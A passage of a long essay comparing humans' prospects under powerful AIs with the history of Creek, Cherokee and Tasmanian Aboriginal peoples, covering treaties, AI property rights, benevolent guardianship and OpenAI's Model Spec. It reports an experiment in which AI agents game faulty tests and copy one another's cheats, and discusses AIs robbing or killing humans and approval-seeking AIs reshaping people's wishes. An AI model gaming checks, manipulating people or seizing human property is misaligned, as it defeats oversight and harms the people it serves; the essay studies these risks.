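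Critics of the case for negotiation give more weight to whether an AI would keep its word. An AI that keeps getting stronger has less to lose each year by breaking its agreement. One proposed remedy is a dead man's switch, a device that would destroy things the AI valued if the AI attacked. The switch would help only if the AI could not disable it, and humans might set it off by accident.

Even without any shift in power, Powell adds, a state may go to war because guarding against an enemy forever would take more resources. Soares gives a similar reason for expecting an AI to kill humans. If watching over humans took an AI 1 unit of resources a year, then at *δ* = 0.95 the total would be equivalent to using 20 units at once, so a war that took fewer than 20 would use less. For a more patient AI, with *δ* = 0.999, the total would be equivalent to 1,000 units. Patience therefore makes an AI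 more likely to keep a promise that benefits it, but also more willing to put a lot of resources into a war that would rid it of a permanent nuisance.

Even an agreement that held might not be good for humans. As with the price of land, they could get little if the AIs would lose little in a fight. Suppose the AIs offered humans one ten-thousandth of everything. That might eventually be a vast fortune, but one ten-thousandth of the Earth's land is only about 15,000 square kilometers. At Bangladesh's population density of about 1,300 people per square kilometer, 8 billion people would need about 6 million square kilometers. Humans would therefore need a large share at the start, when the AIs had the most use for it, or have to accept a small share and a promise of more later.

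### The Creek reservation

Courts can still enforce a treaty that a government has ignored for generations. In the 1830s the United States forced the Creek Nation to leave Georgia and Alabama. The Creek gave up all their land east of the Mississippi, and in return the government guaranteed them a new country in the West, as Gorsuch (2020) recounts in the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*. Congress later broke many of its promises to them, and Oklahoma governed the area for about a century as if the reservation no longer existed.

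The case that revived it was brought by Jimcy McGirt, whom Oklahoma had convicted in 1997 of sexually abusing a child. Under the Major Crimes Act, a federal law, the state had no authority to try Native people for such crimes on a reservation, so McGirt argued that his conviction was invalid. In July 2020 the Supreme Court agreed, five to four. It held that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, which includes most of Tulsa, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). In his dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts called this improbable because nobody had known about the reservation for a century.

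The ruling affected who could prosecute crimes, but the Creek did not get back the land that others now owned. Courts soon applied the same reasoning to other nations in Oklahoma, including the Choctaw. By July 2026 the Choctaw courts' caseload had grown by 1,000 percent, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026). The extent of these rights is still in dispute. A federal appeals court was due to hear arguments on November 17 about whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation and how much authority the Muscogee (Creek) Nation has over members of other tribes, according to *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases* (Pablo, 2026).

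*McGirt* is compatible with *Lone Wolf*. Gorsuch accepted that Congress has the power to break its promises and destroy the reservation (SCOTUSblog 2020). He denied that a state could do so, because that would leave the Creek's rights to the neighbors least likely to respect them. He also required Congress to act openly, writing, "If Congress wishes to withdraw its promises, it must say so" (reprinted by Teaching American History). The treaty therefore protected the Creek against Oklahoma but could not have protected them against Congress.

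An institution did help a people with very little power, which is more than Spirling's conclusion would suggest. But it helped because Oklahoma obeyed a federal court, even though the state had far more people than the Creek Nation and strongly disagreed with the decision. Humans with a treaty could win a similar case against an AI company that was mining their land if the company and the AIs that controlled the police obeyed the court.

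The Creek also benefited because Congress is slow. A law to abolish their reservation has to pass both houses and get the president's signature, and in more than a hundred years Congress never passed one that the Court considered clear enough. An AI government might be able to draft and pass such a law within seconds of losing a case.

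## Would shared property law protect humans who cannot defend themselves?

An AI government that could rewrite any law in seconds might still keep the laws it needed for itself, which could include property law. If AIs owned land, factories and shares under the same rules as people, they might hesitate to rob humans because doing so would weaken the rules that protected their own property. Humans could then be safe even if they had no weapons, did no useful work and the AIs felt no affection for them.

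### Why robbing humans might frighten AIs

Guive Assadi uses this argument to support giving AIs property rights. He starts with Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next. People who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing, so the other states would have less to buy with what they took.

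Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for some of the collapse. And the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner in the country, whereas AIs might rob only humans.

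Guive argues that most AIs would one day be in the humans' position. Suppose there are three generations of AIs, and the newest does every job better than the oldest. The oldest AIs still have their savings but no work. If AIs already accept robbing owners who do nothing useful, the oldest will be the next victims, and they can foresee this. The newest AIs might feel safe but still need the others. If the weaker AIs did 40 percent of the work, they could respond to a robbery of humans by going on strike or demanding higher pay.

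Filan points out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, a benefit that no human conqueror has had. Guive replies that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. Neither claims to know how hard it will be to protect a computer from the AI running on it.

Even a small risk of later losing everything might deter AIs from seizing human property. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all property, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. The seizure multiplies each AI's property by 1/(1 − *h*). If it also adds a probability *q* that the AI will later lose everything, that risk multiplies the AI's expected property by a further 1 − *q*. The AI therefore loses on average whenever *q* is greater than *h*. An added risk above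 1 percent would be enough to deter it if humans owned 1 percent of everything, and a risk above one in a billion would be enough if they owned a billionth.

An AI acting alone would be harder to deter. If it owned 1 percent of everything and took the humans' 1 percent, it would double its property. On average, it would gain from the robbery as long as the added risk of losing everything was below 50 percent. Other owners would suffer most of the damage to confidence in property. The AIs would therefore have to police one another, even if they all agreed that robbing humans was bad for AIs in general.

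### Law without trade, and trade without trust

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares humans living among vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need neighbors who respect their property much more than neighbors who share their values or want their skills. Hanson expects humans to do well if the robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves. But governments have often had one law for insiders and another for everyone else, and Guive tries to explain why AIs wouldn't.

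Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on trade instead. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and an AI that can plan ahead will want to stop this. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They could agree not to destroy each other, but neither could enforce the agreement in court after being destroyed.

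Small contracts could work where that agreement would fail. For example, humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and a court could enforce the deal. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end future exchanges, so trade raises the yearly benefit of peace in the earlier formula for keeping promises. Property also gives an AI something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines, whereas an AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little reason to fear further punishment.

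This argument fails once humans have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to delay this for longer than many people think, but it would not protect people whose land was worth more than their work. Guive's argument can still hold after human labor loses its value, because it only requires AIs to trade with one another. It fails if AIs can rob humans without making other AIs worry about their own property.

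### The Cherokee

The United States took nearly all of the land that Native nations had owned, yet its citizens' property remained among the most secure in the world. Guive replies that much of the taking was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Thomas Jefferson, who took office in 1801, wanted Native people to switch from hunting to modern farming. They would then need only part of their land, perhaps a tenth by Guive's estimate, and the government could press them to sell the rest. In the AXRP interview, Guive calls this economically rational, though not just. Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, broke the government's agreements and took what remained. Guive considers this irrational because of the distrust and wars that followed.

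The Cherokee had largely done what Jefferson asked. Besides their schools, courts and constitution, they had a written language and had built roads and mills, according to *Cherokee Removal*. In the 1830s, supporters of removal said there was little sign of economic progress, but *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart, 1995) found in the statistical record that most Cherokee households produced more food than they needed. *A Measure of History* (Gregg, 2003) found that white farms still produced far more to sell, and that some Cherokee worked in shared labor gangs that distributed food according to need.

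The Cherokee also had a newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix. In May 1828 it used a federal agent's estimate of $494,750 for moving the Chickasaw, another southern nation, to calculate the cost of moving 13,000 Cherokee.

Their success made white Georgians more determined to remove them, because it showed that they meant to stay. The discovery of gold on their land in 1829 increased the pressure. Georgia could also rely on an 1802 agreement in which Jefferson's government promised to buy out the Native nations within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. Jefferson's policy was therefore less of an alternative to Jackson's than Guive suggests, since his government had already promised the remaining tenth to Georgia.

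In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer Native nations in the East land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The House approved it by 102 votes to 97. Saunt argues in *Unworthy Republic* that removal was never inevitable, since many American citizens as well as Native people fought it.

The Supreme Court dismissed the Cherokee's suit against Georgia in 1831 because they were not a foreign state. Georgia also required white people in Cherokee country to hold a state license, and it sentenced the missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labor for living there without one. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following year, and President Jackson did not make the state respect the ruling. In the autumn of 1832, Georgia began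 giving Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, although many Cherokee families were still living on it.

In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up all the nation's land in the East. The Cherokee government protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty with one vote to spare. Soldiers came to remove the Cherokee in 1838. Saunt counts about 15,000 Cherokee among the 80,000 people whom the federal government sent west. The usual figure for Cherokee deaths is 4,000, but *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates considerably fewer.

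### Did settlers fear for their own land?

American taxpayers paid about 44 percent of the total social costs of Cherokee removal, according to Gregg and Wishart. The Cherokee's greatest loss was the land they were not paid for, followed by missed harvests. Relative to annual income, they lost more than the American population has lost in any major war. These figures partly support Guive, since removal was expensive for the country that carried it out. So does the war in Florida, where the Seminole fought removal from 1835 to 1842.

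But as in the later wars for Native land, the people who gained did not pay most of the costs. A Georgian who won a farm in the lottery paid little more than a fee. Removal could therefore be a bad bargain for the country and still greatly benefit the people who demanded it. Guive himself blames Jackson's decision partly on the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

His argument also predicts that other owners should have become nervous about their property, but there is little sign that white owners did. Jenkins and Gray (2023) note that the Congress that passed the Removal Act also passed the Preemption Act of 1830, which let squatters claim and buy land before the government had surveyed it. Squatters were worried about speculators and claim jumpers, and Congress strengthened their rights in the same year it prepared to take away the Cherokee's rights.

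The dispossession of Native people didn't scare off investors either. A review quoted in Book Marks' *Unworthy Republic* credits Saunt with showing how bankers in Boston and London financed it. According to IBW21's *This Land Is Not Your Land*, the government gave lenders the power to force Native owners into sales and forfeitures, so property law was one means of taking their land.

Farming on the former Cherokee land did not collapse as it later did in Bolshevik Russia. Rozema (2012) gives corn harvests from the 1840 census for the Georgia counties there, ranging from about 120,000 bushels in Paulding County to 469,000 in Cass County. Crawford County, farther south, harvested about 1.5 million. The new counties harvested far less, as expected so soon after settlement, but people were evidently willing to plant crops on land the state had just taken from someone else.

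Some settlers may have worried in private, but they invested and farmed as if they trusted their titles. Other Native nations had good reason to think they would be next, and many were. Fighting could make removal more expensive, but not unprofitable for the people who wanted their land.

Property law can therefore exclude a group without collapsing, as long as the remaining owners are confident that they won't be excluded next. White settlers could be confident because they would never become Cherokee. An AI might be less confident because it could one day become obsolete, and this is the best reason to think that Guive's argument would apply better to humans than it did to the Cherokee.

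### Would AIs see themselves in humans?

How much a robbery of humans frightened AIs would depend on why they thought it happened. Every AI that expected to become obsolete should worry if the humans were robbed because they were useless, but no AI would need to worry if they were robbed because they were human.

Guive doubts that AIs would unite against humans as such. He expects many groups to include both, and AIs to have conflicting interests. He thinks giving AIs no rights would make conflict between AIs and humans more likely, because slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. But AIs could find the distinction between humans and AIs convenient without hating humans, because it is easy to check and no AI could be classed as human.

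Guive also argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything, though he treats Tasmania as the clearest exception. In the AXRP interview, he says that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He also recounts how an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax China instead of killing its people and turning the country into pasture. But in these cases the conquerors wanted taxpayers or local rulers who could help them govern. If the Chinese had produced nothing to tax, the Mongols would have had less reason to spare them.

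Filan argues that people could stop killing pigs to set a good example for AIs that may one day be much stronger than people, but hardly anyone does so for that reason. He believes that even most people who work on AI risk eat meat. Guive replies that animals don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about how later AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would know from the start that stronger successors were coming.

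He prefers to compare humans to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man could not understand Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon does not rob him, because both began under the same property law. However, Amazon does not control the police or the legislature, and the ice cream seller can vote, which the Cherokee could not do in Georgia. If AIs could vote, they might outnumber humans by copying themselves. Goldstein and Salib say in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that this could break a democracy. They believe new institutions could solve the problem, but until then a legislature could take human property without breaking any law.

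### One robbery after another

Even if robbing humans would be foolish for almost every AI, one of them might do it anyway. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* AIs does so is 1 − 0.995^*n*, or 39 percent for 100 AIs and 92 percent for 500. After the first robbery, the others have less reason to hold back, because the rule they were protecting is already broken. Guive calls this possibility somewhat concerning. He hopes that AIs would stop one another from robbing humans, as he thinks the United States should have stopped the settlers. Filan answers that the country could hardly have policed its own president.

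*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on whether rule-breaking spreads among AIs, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report the problem if they could not finish honestly. Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

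Punishing the first offender only partly deterred others. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbors' work. On the first problem, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds.

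Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the check had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record showed that it had. If AIs reacted to robbery in the same way, those who objected would have to speak up before others saw the first robber get away with it.

These results are only weak evidence about property. The agents owned nothing, so they had no reason to fear that a broken rule would later hurt them, and Guive's argument depends on that fear. They also copied a cheat that showed them how to pass an otherwise impossible test, whereas AIs might already know how to rob humans. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80 percent of the agents were copies of a single model.

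The spread of cheating also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent who received only their notes was hardly more likely to cheat than usual. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A chain of robberies might therefore end at AIs with firmer principles, if there were enough of them and they were powerful enough to stop the rest.

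Incidents outside such experiments show little sign of AIs policing one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up ways to cheat from a shared message board in 2026. It found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the honest ones may never have known about it.

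### Slow progress and many AIs

Guive's argument requires AIs to develop gradually, so that they spend years earning and owning things under human law before they could do without it. There must also be many AIs with different abilities, and they must find it hard to act as one. A single AI that could run the whole economy by itself would have no other AIs to frighten and no use for property law.

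A sudden leap by one AI could happen if AI research sped itself up. Guive uses a quantity called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. He thinks *r* may recently have had an even chance of being above 1, but would fall if AIs had to do the research with a fixed supply of chips and only the data they could produce themselves. He puts the chance of a runaway acceleration at 5 to 10 percent. In the AXRP interview, he gives a similar figure for the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery if AIs have property rights, and says it may be twice as high if they don't. These are personal guesses, and most of the risk in the estimate with property rights comes from a sudden leap, which property law could not prevent.

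The condition that AIs cannot coordinate too well conflicts with the hope that they could make reliable promises. If treaty bots worked perfectly, AIs could agree to rob humans once, divide the proceeds and never rob one another, so none would have reason to fear being next. Humans would be safest with AIs that could make binding promises to humans but not to each other, and it is hard to see how anyone could build such AIs.

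Even if all the conditions held, humans might keep only part of what they own. Guive expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property, and he argues mainly that AIs would not take everything. Native nations would have lost about nine-tenths of their land under the policy he considers rational.

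## Can a guardian who means well still do serious harm?

An AI that had taken most of humanity's property might still want to look after the people who had lost it. In the 1830s the British colony of Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, gave George Augustus Robinson the job of looking after the island's dispossessed Aboriginal people. He believed he was saving them and promised them safety, but most of those who went into exile died there.

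### The agreement

The Black War began in Tasmania in the mid-1820s, as colonists' sheep farms spread over Aboriginal hunting grounds. It killed more than 200 colonists and several hundred Aboriginal people. In October 1830 Lieutenant Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but the men captured only two.

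Arthur was also trying to negotiate. Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, had persuaded him in 1829 to set up a mission. According to Libraries Tasmania's *George Augustus Robinson (1791–1866)*, it aimed to end the resistance and assimilate Aboriginal people into colonial life. Between 1830 and 1834 Robinson traveled around the island with Aboriginal guides, including Truganini and Wooreddy of the Nuenonne, a people from Bruny Island. The historian Henry Reynolds has suggested that this was a Nuenonne peace mission and that the Nuenonne had recruited Robinson. The evidence fits this view, according to Stevens (2017) in *‘Me Write Myself’*, a study of the exiles' writings. The guides found the food, often chose the route, and sometimes deliberately led Robinson the wrong way.

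Stevens reconstructs the offer from Robinson's journals, Arthur's letters and the exiles' own accounts. If people left their land for a season or two, the government would protect them and supply what they needed, and then they could go home. Many went willingly at first because they were tired of war. Others had less choice. In November 1830 Robinson told one group that bad white men were coming to shoot them all, and pretended to fear for his own life. In 1833 he forced another group to follow him by threatening them with guns.

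Arthur knew exile might kill them. In April 1831 he wrote that even if they pined away, "it is better that they should meet with their death in that way" while the government treated them kindly.

Aboriginal Tasmanians negotiated in the middle of a war, though writers on AI sometimes cite Tasmania as a conquest in which the weaker side had no chance to negotiate. In 1846 the survivors reminded Queen Victoria that they were "not taken Prisoners but freely gave up our Country", and that they had kept their side of the agreement. They had no way to make the government keep its side once they had left their land.

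### Wybalenna

The colony held the exiles on two small islands for about a year while officials looked for a permanent site. In November 1831 it moved them to Flinders Island, where the sergeant in charge treated them as prisoners. Their settlement became known as Wybalenna, and Robinson took over as commandant in late 1835.

By the standards of the time, he ran it generously. The exiles got free food and medical care, could hunt when they liked, and earned wages if they chose to work. Most of the children slept in a dormitory at the house of Robert Clark, the religious teacher, usually with their parents' permission. The staff taught reading, arithmetic, hymns and the Bible. They also tried to stop traditional ceremonies, and in April 1837 they threw confiscated ochre, a pigment used in the rituals, into the sea. The exiles kept holding ceremonies in the bush.

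Stevens describes a busy community with its own politics and rejects the usual picture of a defeated people waiting to die. In her account, groups of women ignored one superintendent after another. Many adults wanted to learn to read, some so that they could write to the governor and ask to go home.

But the Aboriginal Tasmanians at Wybalenna kept dying, largely of lung disease. Three people died in 1832 and 32 in 1833. At least 70 had died by the start of 1837, which was among the worst years. In all, the colony removed about 200 people. Roughly 25 died on the way and about 180 reached Wybalenna, where about 130 died. In 1847 the government moved 47 people from Wybalenna to Oyster Cove, south of Hobart. These figures don't add up exactly, since children were born at Wybalenna and some people left. Oyster Cove was damp and unhealthy. By 1859 only twelve people remained, according to the University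 of Tasmania's *Oyster Cove*.

Colonists falsely called Truganini the last of her people when she died in 1876, and many later writers repeated the claim. Aboriginal women who had lived with seal hunters had a growing number of descendants on the Furneaux Islands, around Flinders Island. Other Aboriginal people had stayed in the colony as servants or gone to sea on whaling ships. The government did not count the islanders because of their mixed ancestry, and this also excluded them from any compensation. Aboriginal people reoccupied Oyster Cove in 1984, and in 1995 the state transferred 3,800 hectares to them, including part of that site.

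### How the harm happened

The guardians decided what was good for the exiles. Arthur and Robinson wanted them to be safe, Christian and "civilized". The exiles wanted safety too, and some became sincere Christians, but above all they wanted to go home. The guardians knew this and gave it little weight.

They then judged the settlement by things easier to show than welfare. In September 1836 Robinson started a handwritten newspaper, the *Flinders Island Chronicle*, written by Thomas Brune, an orphan of about thirteen. The first issue called Robinson "our beloved father" and told readers not to look back on their history. Stevens has little doubt that Robinson dictated it. Robinson had mentioned the newspaper in a report to the government two days before the first issue, and he then took copies to Hobart, where he was hoping for a better job. That month a Hobart newspaper printed his report,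 which claimed that sickness was unknown at Wybalenna.

The following May, Robinson held school examinations over twelve days. Everyone had to say who made them and where God was, and everyone gave the same answers. Brune answered 123 questions. The examiners also noted who was industrious and who was a good husband. The results could improve while the death toll rose, because the examinations did not measure whether people were healthy or wanted to be there.

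Complaints only had an effect when someone higher up chose to act on them. Henry Jeanneret, who became superintendent in 1842, compared the exiles to spoiled children. Walter Arthur, an exile who had helped edit the *Chronicle* as a boy, wrote to outsiders in 1843 that Jeanneret was shooting the people's dogs. The government dismissed Jeanneret that November, officially for mishandling a soldier's injured leg, though Stevens thinks the letters may have contributed. London reinstated him in 1845.

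The exiles then petitioned the queen. They accused Jeanneret of threatening them with pistols, withholding rations and jailing them "because we would not be his slaves". Officials in Hobart delayed forwarding the petition because they doubted that the exiles had produced it. Clark had written it down at the exiles' request, which made it easy to treat the complaints as his. In April 1846 four of the exiles, including Walter Arthur and his wife Mary Ann, wrote to ask whether the petition had arrived, and invited the governor to send someone to check that it was true.

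Their persistence eventually had some effect. An official inquiry took their testimony that October. According to TheCollector's *The “Friendly” Aboriginal Missions in Tasmania That Became a Death Trap*, a senior official in London recommended moving them, preferably back to the main island. The government still did not return their country or let them live without a superintendent, although they had already proposed to support themselves by growing wheat and potatoes.

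Guardians may also treat failure as a reason for more control. Jeanneret thought that wine, spirits and other goods from a shipwreck had made the exiles less contented, so he proposed to stop their tobacco too. When single women left the settlement for days at a time, he ordered them to stay, and they promptly left for three weeks. Robinson became chief protector of Aboriginal people in the Port Phillip district, around Melbourne, even though many of the people already in his care had died. This last step, from failure to more control, is less clear at Wybalenna than the others, since officials also closed the settlement to save money.

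Greed for land explains much of the harm, but not all of it. The colony wanted the island, and exiling its people cleared it without further fighting. Robinson was ambitious as well as kind, and by Stevens's account his ambition had largely overtaken his kindness by the end of 1836. But the staff threw ochre into the sea and taught children to forget their history because they thought it would help, and colonists gained nothing from either.

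### A trustee who lost the accounts

Negligence can do great harm too. From 1887 the United States broke up many reservations into individual plots and held much of that land in trust. It leased the plots to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, collected the money and was supposed to pass it on to the Native owners. Some families with oil wells on their land lived in poverty and had no way of knowing what the government owed them.

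In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued the federal government on behalf of hundreds of thousands of account holders. The case, which became *Cobell v. Salazar*, revealed that the government could not say how much money it had collected or whom it had paid. Many records were missing, and the Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of documents during the lawsuit. In 2008 a federal judge concluded that officials could not complete a proper accounting with the money Congress was likely to provide. An appeals court told them to produce the best accounting they could with the money available.

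The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, of which $1.9 billion went mainly to buying up plots with so many heirs that each owned a tiny fraction. Account holders got $1,000 each in place of the accounting, and many received more for mismanagement of their property. In *Lone Wolf*, the Supreme Court had presumed that Congress acted in good faith when it sold Kiowa land and invested the proceeds. Cobell's lawsuit showed how badly a government could manage such an investment without anyone intending to steal it.

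Unlike the exiles, Cobell could sue the trustee in a court it had to obey, but it still took her more than thirteen years to get a settlement.

### An AI with a distorted idea of human good

A partially aligned AI cares about humans to some degree, or about a distorted version of their good. Training could easily produce this distortion. Developers can't write down everything that makes a human life go well, so they train a system partly on people's ratings of what it does. People sometimes rate answers highly that flatter them or merely look right, so a system could learn to seek approval, much as Robinson learned what pleased officials in Hobart.

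A small error of this kind becomes more dangerous as the guardian grows more powerful. Suppose people need both comfort and freedom, and their welfare is the square root of comfort times freedom. They start with 50 units of each, so their welfare is 50. The guardian measures only their comfort, and it can add a unit of comfort by taking away a unit of their freedom.

| Units the guardian can shift | Comfort | Freedom | Welfare |
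|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With this target, a weak guardian does almost no harm but a strong one ruins people's lives, even though things improve at every step by the guardian's own measure.

An AI might also preserve humans in a form they would reject. It might value people as they appear in its training data, and so prevent them from changing. Or it might care only that their minds kept running, and copy them into computers without asking. It would also have to decide who counted as human, and could leave out anyone who didn't fit its definition. Tasmanian officials believed they were caring for the last of a people, but they left out a part of that people whose numbers were growing.

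If the AI measured its success by approval, it might find it easier to change people than to give them what they wanted. Robinson could only script what a boy said, but an AI that taught every child and talked to every adult each day might make them sincerely grateful. Their gratitude would then be no evidence that they were well off. Every upbringing shapes what people want, so influence alone doesn't prove harm. Better evidence would be whether people would have agreed to the change beforehand if they had understood it, and whether they could still hear from someone who disagreed with the guardian.

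Robinson's influence was limited, and some of it backfired. Walter Arthur had learned to write to become the kind of person his guardians wanted, but he used the skill to complain about them. A more capable guardian might foresee this and teach its wards something else.

### Would a smarter guardian do better?

An optimist can reply that Robinson and the American trustees were ignorant or disorganized, and a superintelligence would be neither. This reply has limits, but it is strong. A superintelligence could probably have cured the lung disease that killed most of the exiles. It would have noticed that the site at Oyster Cove was damp. It could have tracked every lease and payment in Cobell's case and sent each owner a correct statement.

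Better knowledge might also correct some of a guardian's aims. Robinson opposed the ceremonies partly because he believed that people needed Christianity to save their souls. A guardian whose aim depends on a false belief may drop that aim on learning the truth.

But officials knew what the exiles wanted when they broke the promise of return. The exiles, who could see their country across the water on a clear day, told one superintendent after another that they were free people and wanted to go home. A guardian with perfect knowledge but the same priorities would still have kept them on the island, though in better health.

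Greater ability could also remove some warning signs. The deaths at Wybalenna embarrassed the government and gave outsiders a reason to ask questions. Healthy, well-fed wards who had lost every choice that mattered to them would attract much less attention. But if the guardian cared about what people wanted by their own standards, greater ability would help it give them that. Humans would therefore need to get the AI's aims nearly right before it became too powerful for them to correct.

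### AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, has proposed building a benevolent guardian. In August 2025, he said that companies should give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He does not expect humans to stay in charge by being stronger or smarter. He suggests that a superintelligence could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He argues that the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby.

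TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he was still promoting the idea in February 2026. He wants companies to build AI that behaves like a mother instead of an assistant. He argues that people can dismiss an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother".

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists. If mothers' care comes from a mix of hormones, experience and social expectations, engineers have no single instinct to copy. Some mothers also neglect or hurt their children. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the framing and called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

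Hinton's comparison includes one protection that the exiles lacked. A baby controls its mother mainly by crying, which she finds very hard to ignore. An AI that reacted this way to human distress would have to heed people's complaints. But a mother has to work out what is wrong when her baby cries, and she may decide that it is only tired. Adults who objected to an AI's whole plan for them would need it to accept that they might be right, which a mother doesn't usually need to consider with a baby.

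Guardianship is acceptable partly because it ends. Children grow up, and most mothers want them to. The people Jeanneret called "spoiled children" included men who had fought a war and then negotiated a peace, and he had no plan to stop supervising them. Humans could not outgrow a superintelligence without its help, so a good AI mother would have to want people to run their own lives even where it could run them better.

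Hinton could fairly answer that he is comparing this future with extinction, not with human self-government. If humans are going to lose control anyway, they should prefer an AI that cares about them. The proposal is riskier as a reason to give up control early, because humans couldn't remove the AI if it turned out badly.

### Human agency in the Model Spec

OpenAI has tried to limit this kind of benevolence in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the Model Spec around five values: models should be honest and open, do as little harm as possible, stay faithful to what people intend, support human agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains the last two. A model supports agency by making people better able to understand their situation and run their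 own lives. It acts with care by considering everyone its work affects, respecting social and professional norms, and being reliable.

OpenAI's new Model Spec directly addresses the kind of mistake Robinson made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model is "risking paternalism or worse" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user writes an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. Models must also support human efforts to oversee, correct or shut them down.

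The rules in OpenAI's Spec are good, and clearer than any the superintendents at Wybalenna worked under. But they would bind an AI only if they described what it does, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

The rules would also have to settle hard cases. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model much about difficult choices. The angry email is an easy case because the user loses little either way. Suppose instead that a town votes against a health program that an AI expects would save a hundred lives. Acting on care would mean going ahead with the program, while respecting the town's agency would mean accepting the vote. If the AI can override agency whenever it expects a large enough benefit, then respect for agency won't restrain a guardian as confident of doing good as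 Robinson was.

Someone outside OpenAI would also need the power to enforce the rules, because the company writes the Spec and can change it. The same revision removed a section telling models to love humanity, and Mowshowitz considers the removal a mistake. The revision also let users override a rule about controlling side effects that they previously couldn't. Outside auditors could test whether models respect people's choices, and a law could require the company to fix any that don't.

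Finally, the people affected would need a way to stop the AI themselves. Under the Spec, models should accept correction mainly from OpenAI and from the developers and users they work for. Someone whose benefits or medical care depends on a model that another organization runs may be none of these. The exiles' superintendent also had to accept correction from his superiors. In January 1846, the exiles learned that London had decided about five months earlier to reinstate him.

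## Who would speak for humans inside an AI society?

The exiles at Wybalenna got an official inquiry only because a few more powerful people were willing to act on their letters. A people that cannot force its rulers to listen needs a constituency, a group inside the dominant society that is willing and able to defend it. Native nations in the United States had one early on, though it often lost, as it narrowly did over the Indian Removal Act.

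Those defenders were human, like the people they defended. An AI society might have no equivalent defenders, which is probably the most important way humans could be worse off than the peoples on reservations.

### Standing Bear's case

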